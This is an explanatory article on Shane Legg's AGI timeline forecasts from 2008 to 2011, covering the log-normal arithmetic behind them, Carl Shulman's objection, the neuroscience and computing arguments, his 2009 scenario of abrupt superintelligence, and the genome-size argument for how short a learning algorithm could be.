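# Shane Legg's early AGI timelines and the arguments from brain and genome complexity

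## What did Shane Legg predict about AGI between 2008 and 2011?

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the range of cognitive abilities a person has. In the years around DeepMind's founding, Legg published forecasts of when AGI would arrive, most of them on his personal blog, the Vetta Project. They centred on the second half of the 2020s. He based his case on the growth of computing power and on what neuroscientists were learning about the brain. A separate argument is that the brain's learning machinery must have a short description, because the human genome holds too little information to describe a brain in detail.

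After a master's degree in Auckland and some years as a programmer, Legg took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter in Lugano, Switzerland, and defended it on 17 June 2008. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that learns to behave optimally in an extremely wide range of environments. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used it to define intelligence formally and to work out the limits on agents that people can build. One result was that a prediction algorithm cannot be both simple and extremely powerful. He discussed whether highly intelligent machines might exist in the foreseeable future only at the end of the thesis.

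By 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where the neuroscientist Peter Dayan supervised him. At the end of each year, he reviewed his predictions on the Vetta Project. His predicted date for AGI was the prediction he had held longest.

Legg did not define AGI precisely in these forecasts. He wrote "roughly human level AGI" and gave no test for it. TIME describes AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg offered a stricter test, under which a machine counts as AGI once people who make some effort can no longer find a cognitive task at which it performs below human level. A machine could be "roughly human level" in the 2009 sense and still fail that test on some unusual task. Legg also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that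 it had.

### The dates in order

In an undated interview with the journalist Jonathan Despres, *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg predicted, "Human level AI will be passed in the mid 2020's", after a boom in AI around 2020 and possibly a market correction. He expected things to get "really crazy" at some point after that, between 2025 and 2040. The interview dates from 2008 or 2009, because it cites his finished thesis and places the 2010s in "the next decade".

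On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke to an audience of 50 at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the last of the 43 slides was headed "A vision of the early 2020's". This was a scenario rather than a forecast, but Legg set it only slightly earlier than the date he was giving elsewhere.

The main statement came two months later. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for ten years the prediction had been "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". This time he tried to be more exact and gave three figures:

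- a mode of about 2025, the mode being the single likeliest date;
- a mean of 2028, the mean being the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability;
- a 90% "credibility region" of 2018 to 2036, a range of dates to which he gave 90% probability in total.

The mean was later than his earlier date, but Legg explained that he had not become more pessimistic. When he wrote down his beliefs, he saw that he gave some probability to the years from 2030 to 2040, which raised the mean.

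The claim that Legg's estimate had stayed the same for ten years rests on his own account. In the same post, he wrote that he had been exposed to far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and that this had clarified his thinking about AI. Yet his most likely date for AGI was still 2025, as it had been in 1999. If his account is right, the year's neuroscience may have given him better reasons for the 2025 estimate, but he didn't originally get the estimate from it.

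In *The Teenies*, a list of predictions for the 2010s from the same winter, Legg expected some research groups to build small AGIs by 2020, but said these would be "nowhere near human level intelligence". This is consistent with a distribution that gives human-level AGI only a small probability before 2020.

In the December 2010 review, Legg repeated his AGI forecast and said it dated from 1999. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028.

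In June 2011 LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the risks of AI, published an interview with Legg. The interviewer asked by what years he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, without further comment.

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on the Vetta Project that his prediction was again unchanged at "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025", provided nothing crazy happened, such as a nuclear war. He also predicted a more limited "proto-AGI" within eight years.

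### What the figures imply

These statements use three kinds of central date (the mode, the median and the mean), so comparing them takes a little arithmetic. The blog posts don't give the median, the date that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The waiting time itself has a long late tail, because AGI can't arrive before the starting date but could arrive very long after it. The tail makes the mean later than the median but doesn't move the mode, so the mode always comes first, followed by the median and then the mean.

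If μ is the average of the logarithm and σ² its variance, then

mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2).

Legg did not say what date to count from, so this calculation assumes the start of 2010, just after his December 2009 post. The mode is then 15 years away and the mean 18. Dividing the mean by the mode eliminates μ and gives exp(1.5σ²) = 18/15, so σ² = ln(18/15)/1.5, or about 0.12. The median is therefore 16.9 years away, in late 2026. Counting from 2000 instead barely changes that date.

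The same curve can be used to check Legg's published 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The shortest interval that holds 90% of the probability, a standard choice for a skewed distribution, runs from about 2018 to 2037. This is closer to Legg's range than the interval that leaves 5% at each end, which runs from about 2019 to 2040, and his word "region" suggests he had something like the shortest interval in mind. The three figures he gave in 2009 therefore agree with one another. On the fitted curve, 2036 is close to his 90% date rather than his 95% date, since there is roughly a 10% chance that AGI arrives later.

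Counted from the middle of 2011, the three dates in the June 2011 answers also happen to lie close to a log-normal curve, but a much wider one, with its mode in about 2021 and its mean in about 2032. The table compares the forecasts; ≈ marks a calculated date, and the last row counts from the start of 2012.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | Mode | 50% chance by | Mean | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
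| December 2009 | ≈2020 | 2025 | ≈2026 | 2028 | ≈2036 |
| June 2011 | 2018 | ≈2021 | 2028 | ≈2032 | 2050 |
| December 2011 | ≈2021 | 2025 | ≈2026 | 2028 | ≈2036 |

The forecasts differ most in the last column. Legg's 2009 curve puts less than 1% of the probability after 2050, while in June 2011 he put 10% there. Yet in December he called the old forecast unchanged. Catastrophes don't explain the gap, because he set them aside in both June and December. Perhaps he gave the interviewer quick round numbers, or perhaps he never had a settled view about the late tail. Either way, his central dates stayed within a few years of each other and deserve to be taken seriously as a stable opinion, unlike his tail estimates.

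Later accounts have blurred these dates. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, published after the interview with Patel, Legg had estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 more than twenty years earlier, influenced by Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Legg's own account at the time was that he had predicted 2025 since 1999. He first gave 2028 in 2009, as a mean, and first gave it even odds in June 2011. In a distribution with a late tail, more than half the probability falls before the mean, and on the fitted curve about 57% falls before the start of 2028. The claim that Legg had said "50% by 2028" since 2009 is therefore imprecise, though it is only about a year off the implied median.

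Readers began blurring the distinction between the mode and the mean of Legg's forecast in the month he made it. Al Fin's blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) has "2025!" in its headline and "around the year 2025 to 2028" in its text, as if the mode and the mean were the ends of a range.

### Carl Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, criticized the 2009 forecast in the comments under the post. He doubted that most people with comparable ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give similarly clustered dates. He argued that Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions to justify 90% confidence in the window from 2018 to 2036.

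This objection is to the width of the forecast, and it would hold even if 2025 were the best single guess. If several well-informed people look at much the same evidence and reach dates decades apart, the evidence does not settle the matter, and each of them should treat that disagreement as a sign that their own reading could be wrong. One of them can justify a narrow range only by knowing something the others do not or by pointing to their mistake.

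Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use in designing an AGI, and thought about the exponential growth of computing power. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias here", both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all these areas.

As a counterexample, Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that, as far as he recalled, Tenenbaum approached the problem from cognitive science, which Legg thought was unlikely to help much in building AGI. When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he had seen, Legg said not a lot. People had sent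 him a few example papers some years before, and the work usually struck him as shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". He thought the solid answers were coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

This reply has some merit. A forecaster need not give every clever person's predicted date the same weight, and if the relevant facts were at the intersection of three subjects, people who knew only one of them had less to go on. Shulman was also reporting Tenenbaum's opinion secondhand, without Tenenbaum's dates or reasons.

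But it does not answer the objection. People who already suspect that AGI is near are the most likely to study neuroscience for hints on how to build it, so their agreement would look much the same whether or not the hints were any good. Legg acknowledged this but left his range unchanged. His case against Tenenbaum was weaker still, because he set aside an expert's judgement on the basis of a field that he admitted knowing only slightly. He did not address Tenenbaum's qualifications in AI and neuroscience, which Shulman had cited.

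Surveys suggest that AGI forecasts depend on who is asked. AI Impacts (2018), a research group that collects forecasts about AI, describes a poll of 60 participants at AGI-11, a 2011 conference for people working on AGI. Nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030. Legg's curve puts about 68% of the probability before that year, which places him in the more optimistic half of a group self-selected for interest in the subject. In a less self-selected group, 26 contributors to a volume on converging technologies, which the US National Science Foundation had backed, gave a median date of 2085 for an AI functionally equivalent to the human brain. These surveys don't prove Legg's date wrong, and few people in either group are likely to have had his mix of knowledge, but the results support Shulman's premise that informed people disagreed by decades.

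If Legg's 2009 range had taken the disagreement seriously, it would have been closer to the one he gave in June 2011. In 2009 he put a 90% probability on AGI arriving in the 18 years from 2018 to 2036, whereas in the 2011 interview he put 80% on the 32 years from 2018 to 2050.

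## Why did Legg think the brain made AGI likely in the 2020s?

Legg gave his fullest reasons in the December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The argument has five steps:

1. Computers will soon be so fast that speed is no longer the obstacle to AGI.
2. The remaining problem is to find the right algorithms.
3. The brain already works, and at a high level it looks like a sensible design for an AGI.
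4. Neuroscientists have nearly worked out one major part of that design, the system that learns from rewards.
5. They are far from understanding the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is central to perception, planning and language. But within about ten years machine learning will produce something that can do its job.

Legg expected the computers, the theory of reward learning and the substitute for cortex to be available by about 2020. He thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, so he seems to have allowed about five years to put the parts together, though he didn't explain that interval.

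### Computing power

Legg started from a graph of the fastest computers' speeds over the previous 50 years. The speeds were in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) on LINPACK, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations. The first two points after 2010 represented supercomputers already under construction. A more speculative point, in 2019, was for the first machine to reach 10^18 FLOPS (one exaflop), which IBM was then discussing. Legg predicted about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020.

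Desktop machines were following the same trend. A PC with two high-end graphics cards already reached about 10^13 FLOPS. Legg had also read that weaker graphics cards made large deep belief networks learn about a hundred times faster. These are layered neural networks that learn a model of their input mostly without labels.

Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI. He never said how many operations per second an AGI would need, so this conclusion rests on how large the numbers were. He addressed two reasons the brain might be out of reach. One was that it might exploit quantum effects, which a quantum physicist at University College London had told him was "a lot of bull". The other was a commenter's point that the brain runs on 30 watts. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. A hundred cores at a tenth of the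 speed therefore use no more power than one fast core and do ten times the work, if the problem can be split into parallel pieces. Graphics cards were moving in that direction, though they were still many orders of magnitude away from the brain.

The exaflop machine arrived a little late. In November 2020 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, scored 0.442 exaflops on the LINPACK test, according to TOP500 (2020), which ranks supercomputers. Fugaku reached 2.0 exaflops on a separate test that allows less precise arithmetic, of the kind neural networks can use. Frontier, in the United States, was the first machine to pass one exaflop on LINPACK, at 1.102 exaflops. TOP500 announced this in *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) on 30 May 2022, about a year and a half after the end of 2020.

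On the same test, the forecast for 2030 will almost certainly fail. TOP500 (2026) ranked a Chinese machine, LineShine, first in June with 2.198 exaflops, and it was still first in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The top score took four years to double, whereas Legg's forecast required it to double about every year and a half. To reach the forecast 10^20 FLOPS, it would have to rise 45-fold by the end of 2029. Even the combined speed of all 500 machines on the November list was only 19.57 exaflops, less than a fifth of that figure (翁, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, 2026).

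However, Shilov (2026) pointed out in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that these lists have become a poor guide to the computing power available for AI, because AI data centres now take so much of the new hardware. 翁 cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, so a cluster of 100,000 would supply about 10^20. Legg's forecast was too optimistic for the benchmark he plotted, but he was right that AGI designers would have enormous computing power.

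He also thought extra computing power would make the algorithms easier to find, because people could use it in the search and could use less efficient algorithms.

### The brain as a design

Legg saw the brain as a system that builds up layers of abstraction over time, for both perception and action. When a person walks to a shop, for example, muscle contractions make up steps, steps make up the walk, and the walk is part of an errand, so the person doesn't plan each contraction. Legg also saw a system for precisely timed movement and, underlying all of this, reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards which actions to take.

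Legg listed further features that an engineer might want in a sophisticated learner. The brain rewards itself for finding informative cues, keeps track of uncertainty and of changes in its surroundings, monitors context, and even seems to reward the development of concepts. He thought that just outlining what neuroscience offered AGI designers would fill a 20-page journal paper, which he was considering writing with colleagues at the Gatsby Unit. On 10 March 2010 he gave a talk on the subject at Oxford, announced in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). In his abstract, he conceded that much about the brain was still unknown, but he planned to argue that the parts already understood gave useful design insights for AGI.

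One feature on his list was that the brain learns from rewards in both a "model-free" and a "model-based" way. Suppose a driver takes the same road home every day and hears on the radio that a bridge on it has closed. A model-free learner has stored only how well each turn has worked out, so it has to reach the closed bridge, perhaps several times, before it stops choosing that road. A model-based learner has something like a map, so it can mark the bridge as closed and work out another route before setting off. Planning takes much more computation, so a good design might rely on habit in familiar situations and plan when something has changed. Legg thought the brain switches between the two.

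The blog Al Fin rejected this approach, arguing that human intelligence "is not algorithmic". It offered little support for that claim beyond the complexity of the cortex, and it conceded that machines might reach human-level intelligence by a different, algorithmic route. Legg's forecast could therefore come true even if he was wrong about the brain.

### Temporal difference learning and dopamine

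Legg's best evidence came from temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning that corrects each prediction of reward by the next one. The learner gives each state it can be in a value, which is the total reward it expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it updates the value of the state it has just left:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

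V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the old and new states, and r is any reward received between them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a delayed reward counts. The prediction error δ measures how much better or worse the learner's prospects look than they did a moment ago, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, and gets juice worth 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the values of the light and the tone start at 0.

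- On the first trial, the step from light to tone gives an error of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the light's value stays at 0. The juice then gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.5.
- On the second trial, the step from light to tone gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, before any juice has arrived, and the light's value rises to 0.225. The juice now gives an error of only 0.5, which raises the tone's value to 0.75.

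After many trials, the tone's value settles at 1 and the light's at 0.9. The juice then causes no error, because the monkey fully expects it. The error now occurs at the light, because nothing predicts it. If the juice doesn't follow the tone, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Recordings from the brain closely resembled this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the macaque experiments that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more when an unexpected reward, or a cue that predicted a reward, appeared. The same neurons did not react to a fully expected reward and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The three researchers proposed that dopamine carries the error δ. Legg was learning the theory from Dayan, his supervisor, who had helped propose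 it.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced temporal difference learning in the 1980s, before the discovery about dopamine. They drew on experiments on animal behaviour. The dopamine recordings later gave AGI designers a reason to trust a method they already had.

When Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand human reinforcement learning within ten years, they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked. One open question was which version of the algorithm the brain uses. There was evidence for actor-critic methods, which separate choosing actions from judging them; Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the learner will take the best available action next; and Sarsa, which values an action by what the learner actually does next. Legg expected this to "clear up in the next year or so".

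Experiments have since directly supported the basic idea. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a tone added later, because the food no longer surprises it. But when Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue, as Dudhabhate and Costa describe. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They stimulated neurons in the mouse striatum, a region that exchanges signals with the dopamine system, in seven patterns that included steady pulses and ramps. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, and the equation for δ fitted the responses better than a simple rate of change did. This is good evidence that the circuit computes a temporal difference.

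Other results don't fit the temporal difference account of dopamine. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when the rewards are further apart, so the total they learn over a fixed period doesn't depend on how many times the cue and reward occur together. Standard models predict that more pairings mean more learning. Dopamine also plays a role in learning that involves no reward. Some researchers therefore propose that it signals errors in an animal's whole internal model of the world, which would make it part of model-based learning too. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new paradigm that will either greatly improve the temporal difference account or abandon it.

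The experts Legg consulted were right that they had a decent outline, but they badly underestimated how long it would take to fill in the rest. This did little harm to his forecast, because engineers could use temporal difference learning without knowing exactly what dopamine does.

### A substitute for cortex

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He expected much more detailed wiring diagrams soon but thought they would explain little by themselves. Researchers had only limited tools for observing the cortex at work, and even with better tools they would struggle to interpret what they saw. He suspected that research on the cortex would be of little use to AGI developers for at least five years.

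He looked to machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years it would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill the role of cortex, and he named four lines of work that might lead there:

- deep belief networks;
- temporal graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities influence one another over time;
- liquid computation, in which a simple output layer learns to read the activity of a fixed, tangled network;
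- slow feature analysis, which picks out the aspects of a changing input that change slowly, such as which object is in view.

So although Legg's argument starts from the brain, its hardest step depends on machine learning succeeding. He had the least evidence for this step, which he called a guess and planned to spend most of 2010 looking into.

Legg's bet went well, though none of the four methods became dominant. Nearly all investment in AI now goes into transformers trained on massive datasets, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026). A transformer is a layered network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input when processing the other parts. Legg's general description fits a transformer language model quite well. The model has a hierarchy of layers, handles sequences, and is generative because it learns to produce text like the text it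 has seen. Transformers existed by his date, the end of 2019, but chatbots built on them came into wide use a few years later, so he was somewhat early. Transformers also fill only part of the cortex's role. Zador and colleagues note that large language models write working code and solve open problems in mathematics, but that most deployed AI systems stop learning once their training ends.

Researchers disagree about how much these networks owe to neuroscience. Zador and colleagues trace all the major leaps in AI to it. They say the layered networks that transformed computer vision came from studies of the visual cortex, and that the transformer's attention mechanism draws on how the cortex allocates resources to the most relevant inputs. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only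 loosely and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. According to *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026), transformers dominate because they scale well on existing hardware, not because they are biologically plausible. *More than MACs* (2025) likewise attributes the path from early computer vision to chatbots mainly to large-scale computing.

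The case for crediting scale and engineering rather than neuroscience is stronger for transformers. Neuroscience may well have suggested that a network should attend to some inputs more than others, but that idea leaves almost all of the design unspecified. Artificial neural networks did begin as models of neurons, but that had been known since the 1940s, and Legg's forecast depended on what neuroscience would contribute after 2009.

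### Does each hint shrink the search?

A commenter on the December 2009 post had read a fair number of neuroscience papers that year and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg offered reinforcement learning as a counterexample. Many people had told him over the years that it had nothing to do with AGI, but the brain does it, which he considered a good hint that it can be an important part of a working design. He saw another hint in the brain's use of both model-based and model-free learning, and a third in its internal rewards for informative cues. As such hints accumulate, he wrote, "the space in which a working design is known to exist contracts exponentially".

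If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten independent hints leave one design in 1,024. But if each hint has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten are right and the right design is still in the search space. Narrowing the search this way may still be worthwhile for a researcher choosing what to try next, but it's a weak basis for confidence that the search will succeed.

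A hint also has to be specific enough to implement. Temporal difference learning is specific enough that programmers can write it in a few lines. But an engineer told to "use layered abstraction, as the cortex does" would still know very little about how to make the layers learn.

The hints also don't give a date. To get one, Legg would have needed to know how many designs there were to begin with and how fast researchers could test them. A thousandfold reduction could shorten a search from ten thousand years to ten, or from a billion years to a million. The argument supports the claim that neuroscience speeds up the search, but Legg's dates came from the computing trend, the experts' expectations and his own guess about cortex.

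Legg's later colleagues Hassabis, Kumaran and others made a more careful version of the same case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They also started from a vast space of possible designs, very few of which work, and from the brain as the only proof that a working one exists. They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and support existing ones. If an algorithm performs poorly but is found to be central to how the brain works, engineers have a reason to put more effort into it. They treated biological plausibility as a guide rather than a requirement, which leaves room for good designs that don't resemble the brain.

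### The Halloween scenario

Two months before the post, Legg had presented most of the same ideas in his talk at Birkbeck College, which had a more alarming ending. Wood, who chaired the meeting, described the talk in detail. Roughly the first 30 slides covered algorithms. Legg showed that MC-AIXI, a program that approximates Hutter's AIXI on a real computer, could learn noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, simple mazes and Pac-Man without built-in strategies. He then turned to the brain's reward system, where researchers were using genetically modified mice to switch individual parts on and off and find out what each one did.

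The last slide made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- desktop computers with petaflop speed (10^15 FLOPS) would be widely available;
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks;
- scientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some would get results promising enough to be given time on the supercomputers of the day, which would run at exaflop speed. He thought this move would be dangerous because an algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop would suddenly have a thousand times the computing power, and machine superintelligence might appear abruptly, with unpredictable results. He also expected that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then, meaning no framework for building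 AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

Wood considered two responses. Researchers could shift their effort from AGI to safety, but that would be very hard to bring about because groups all over the world worked independently. Or people could look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless given the progress he saw. A commenter, Dirk Bruere, added that people could probably work out how to make AGI friendly only once they understood AGI, by which time it might be too late.

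Events unfolded differently. Research groups did gain access to enormous computers, but most of the money went into transformers rather than brain-like designs. Companies developed their models on large clusters and made them bigger in stages, so they could see what each size could do before they built the next. Nobody perfected an almost human-level algorithm on a desktop and then moved it to a machine a thousand times faster. Legg was right about safety, however, because by the early 2020s nobody had a practical theory that could guarantee a superintelligent machine would be safe.

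## Did Legg argue from the size of the genome, and does that argument work?

Legg's case for AGI in the 2020s drew on what neuroscientists had learned about how the brain works. The genome-size argument starts instead from how little information it takes to build a brain. It goes like this:

1. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information.
2. With an ordinary womb and upbringing, that genome is enough to produce a brain that can learn language, mathematics and everything else people learn.
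3. So the brain's learning machinery has a description no longer than the genome, plus whatever it takes to describe how cells read the genome.
4. So a computer program that learns as well as a person need not be much longer than that.

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a billion zeros has a tiny description length because a one-line program can print it. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about a billion bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can produce it. A brain could have an enormous number of parts and still have a short description if a few rules generate most of them.

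### How much information is in the genome?

Each base pair in DNA is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People inherit two copies, but these are so alike that the second adds little information.

This figure is too high for the brain alone, since the genome also encodes the rest of the body, and much of it is repetitive. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, gave a far lower estimate in *One Half an Argument*, an essay for the online magazine Edge. He started with 800 million bytes, removed the redundancy, and arrived at 23 million bytes, which he called "less than Microsoft Word". His example of redundancy was a sequence called Alu, which recurs hundreds of thousands of times.

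Ordinary compression can't shrink the genome that far. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* estimates that a program can compress a single copy by about 25%, and both copies together to 4.6 billion bits. The repeated sequences have picked up different mutations, and a program has to record those differences to reproduce the genome exactly. Kurzweil's 97% reduction makes sense only if most of the differences don't matter to the organism, which may well be true but is a judgement about biology. A program can also compress one person's genome below 120 million bits by listing only how it differs from a reference human genome. That number is no use here, because the reference already contains the design of a human brain.

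Michael Nielsen, a physicist, instead compared the human and chimpanzee genomes in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumed half, which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English.

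| Estimate | Bits | Megabytes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits per base pair | 6.2 billion | 775 | One copy of the genome, uncompressed |
| Asimov Press | 4.6 billion | 575 | Both copies, compressed |
| Kurzweil | 184 million | 23 | One copy, without what he considered redundant |
| Nielsen | 125 million | 16 | Half the difference between humans and chimpanzees |

The last two estimates are close only by coincidence. Nielsen's estimate leaves out everything that humans and chimpanzees share, including most of what it takes to grow a brain. He guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference, but admitted that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the human brain might be only a minor upgrade on theirs.

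All four figures are tiny compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. Nielsen allowed ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections and got about 70 quadrillion bits, more than ten million times the size of the raw genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections and can only contain rules for growing them. Chance and experience must determine the rest.

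### What Legg wrote about genes and the brain

When Legg discussed the genes' contribution to the brain, he stressed how large it was. In April 2007, while still a doctoral student, he joined an argument on an AGI mailing list about Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue on an IBM supercomputer. Another member, Eugen Leitl, considered the project's model simple because its complexity was in the data about neurons and not in the code. Legg agreed that the complexity was in the data but denied that this made the model simple. He wrote that a "sizable" amount of the information used to construct the brain comes from the genes.

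Loosemore (2007) quoted the exchange in a further reply, including Legg's examples of wiring that people are born with:

- The optic tract, which carries signals from the eyes, runs to three particular structures: the lateral geniculate nucleus, the pretectum and the superior colliculus.
- The lateral geniculate nucleus connects to the striate cortex, the first visual area, and not to other parts of the cortex.
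- Two visual pathways end in different layers of that area, the magnocellular pathway in layer 4Cα and the parvocellular pathway in layers 4A and 4Cβ.
- The cortex connects to the putamen and caudate nucleus but not to the subthalamic nucleus.

Legg was wrong about the last one, since parts of the cortex do connect directly to the subthalamic nucleus, but he said he could list pages of others. He claimed that the inborn part of the brain's wiring is "non-trivial" and that nobody could ignore it in a working brain simulation. He did not claim that all the wiring is genetic, "or even a sizable proportion of it".

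Leitl objected to the word "sizable", because a few billion base pairs don't amount to 10^10 bits. By the arithmetic above, he is right, but only narrowly. He also pointed out that the genome does nothing over seconds and very little over minutes. Someone who copies the anatomy of an adult brain can therefore ignore how the genes built it, and would need to model the genes only if they wanted to grow a brain from a fertilized egg.

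That is right, but it assumes that somebody can get the copy. In the comments under *The Teenies*, in early 2010, Legg guessed that computers able to simulate a system the size of a brain were 15 to 25 years away. He didn't expect brain scans to be good enough by then, because they would show the overall wiring but not basic details such as the strengths of the synapses, the connections between neurons. A modeller would have to get those strengths some other way, perhaps by letting the simulated brain develop and learn, in which case the inborn wiring would matter again.

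Loosemore asked the list to imagine aliens who discover some chess-playing supercomputers and map all the cables and circuit-board tracks. The aliens would understand virtually nothing about how the machines play chess, because that depends on what happens inside the chips and in the software. He thought the same was true of Legg's wiring diagrams. He then argued from the size of the genome, reckoning that perhaps 14,000 brain-specific genes could encode the gross wiring of one supercomputer and some powerful algorithms, which would then have to produce adult intelligence by interacting with the world. Counting genes is a crude way to measure information, since DNA outside the genes helps control when and where they are active. In this exchange, though, Loosemore, not Legg, reasoned from a small genome to a compact set of learning algorithms. Legg was warning against treating the genetic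 part as negligible.

In the last chapter of his thesis, finished the next year, Legg considered three routes to intelligent machines: scaling down AIXI until it can run on a real computer, copying the brain, and artificial evolution. He wanted to show only that nobody could rule out such machines, and he gave no date. He argued that much of the brain's complexity is irrelevant to AI, because whole subsystems regulate things like breathing, hunger and sleep. He also estimated the brain's computing power, a figure his 2009 forecast lacks. With 10^14 synapses and neurons firing about 100 times a second, the brain would perform roughly 10^16 operations per second. If that was 100 times too low, he wrote, a fast enough computer was ten years away. That computer would need to perform 10^18 operations per second, the speed he later forecast for 2020.

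In a comment on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg came closest to saying that the brain might have a simple underlying design. He liked echo state computation, a close relative of the liquid computation on his list of possible substitutes for cortex. It showed him that a system could compute many things at once in a convoluted way and still have an extremely simple design, and he thought some of the brain's processing might be similar. He was reasoning from machine learning, not genetics. Legg does not derive a date from the size of the genome in the thesis, the 2009 forecast, *The Teenies* or the abstract that Oxford Martin School published for his March 2010 talk, so these sources give no basis for attributing that argument to him.

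### Does a small genome mean a short program?

Kurzweil's use of the argument set off a public dispute in August 2010 with the biologist PZ Myers, after a press summary of a talk that Kurzweil had given, as *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) recounts. One difficulty with the argument is that DNA does nothing by itself. A fertilized egg has to read it, in a womb, under the laws of chemistry and physics. A compressed film is similar: the file may be small, but it will play only on a device that already has the software to decode it. If L stands for description length, the most the argument can establish is roughly

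L(newborn brain) ≤ L(genome) + L(decoder).

Defenders can reply that the decoder adds little, because the genome also encodes the proteins that make up cells and wombs, and the laws of physics take up few pages. This is a good reply about description length, since the definition puts no limit on how long the program takes to run, but it is much weaker as a claim about software that anyone could use. A program that simulated an embryo molecule by molecule might be short, but no computer could finish running it. A faster program would need shortcuts, and nobody knows how long their description would be. But an engineer doesn't have to grow tissue, so most of the genome's instructions may be unnecessary. The size of the genome is therefore a useful yardstick, but it sets no strict upper or lower limit on the length of a practical program.

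Legg's result that a prediction algorithm cannot be both simple and extremely powerful also limits how short a learner can be. For any program p that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's prediction. The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than p, since it only has to run p and flip the answer, yet p gets every bit wrong. So a predictor that can eventually learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must have a description of about n bits or more.

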